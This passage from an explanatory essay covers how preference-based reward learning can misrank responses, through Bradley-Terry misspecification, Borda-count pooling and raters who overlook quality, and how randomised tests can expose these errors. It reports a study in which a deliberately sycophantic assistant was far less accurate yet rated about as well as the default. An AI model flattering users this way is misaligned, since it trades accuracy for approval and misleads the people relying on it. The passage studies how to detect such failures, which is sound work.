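The true ranking is B, A, C. No mixture of comparisons can produce that ranking, because these scores always put C in the middle unless all three are tied. Comparing the pairs equally often does put B, the best response, first. If more than about 65 per cent of comparisons are between A and C, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs, the fit ranks B last. The starting policy writes all three responses equally often, so the error doesn't come from a response being rare.

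AuxDPO, the remedy from Gopalan and colleagues, adds variables to the loss so that the fit is not restricted to rewards the policy can express. It matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. Random price shocks corrected misspecification for a seller that needed to estimate only the effect of price, but a reward model has to rank many different responses.

Equal sampling can also put the wrong response first, even when each response has its own score. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which response A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters easily see why B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. Suppose A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 88 per cent of the time. When people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 64 per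 cent for B and 60 per cent for A. B therefore ranks first, although A beats both B and C in most comparisons.

Ranking by average win rate in this way is called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that preference learning follows the same rule when it pools raters who differ in ways the data don't record.

A method that looks for a response no other response beats, such as INPO, would favour A, but it won't help if raters notice A's advantages so rarely that A loses to B. Xing proved that comparisons alone can't distinguish a small difference in quality from a large one that raters overlook. Developers would have to make the difference easier to see, for example by giving raters more time or better tools for checking facts.

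### What randomisation can still detect

Random assignment can expose rater error if developers also measure something besides approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to four versions of an assistant, to either discuss policy or improve their emails. They separately tested each version by challenging its answers to factual questions. The version instructed to be objective scored 82 per cent, the default 60 per cent and the most sycophantic version 9 per cent.

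Users still rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. Their ratings of the default and the most sycophantic version didn't differ significantly, despite the large gap in accuracy. Without the factual test, the ratings would have counted against the most accurate assistant.

Randomisation can also test why a response earns approval. At Meta, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a "love" reaction, perhaps because people often react at the end of a conversation. Meta could add farewells to randomly chosen responses and see whether reactions increase. If they didn't, the reward model would be rewarding farewells that accompany good endings but don't cause them.

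Comparing randomly chosen pairs can also reveal that no set of scores fits the preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. In Xing's example they add up to about 2. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.4, so 300 comparisons in total are enough to detect the problem. A policy that writes only B would never produce the outputs needed for these comparisons. Xing applied the same idea to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and found cycles larger than sampling noise could explain.

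This test does not detect a consistent bias towards flattery. If flattery adds the same amount to an answer's score in every comparison, the additions cancel around the cycle and the Bradley–Terry model still fits perfectly.
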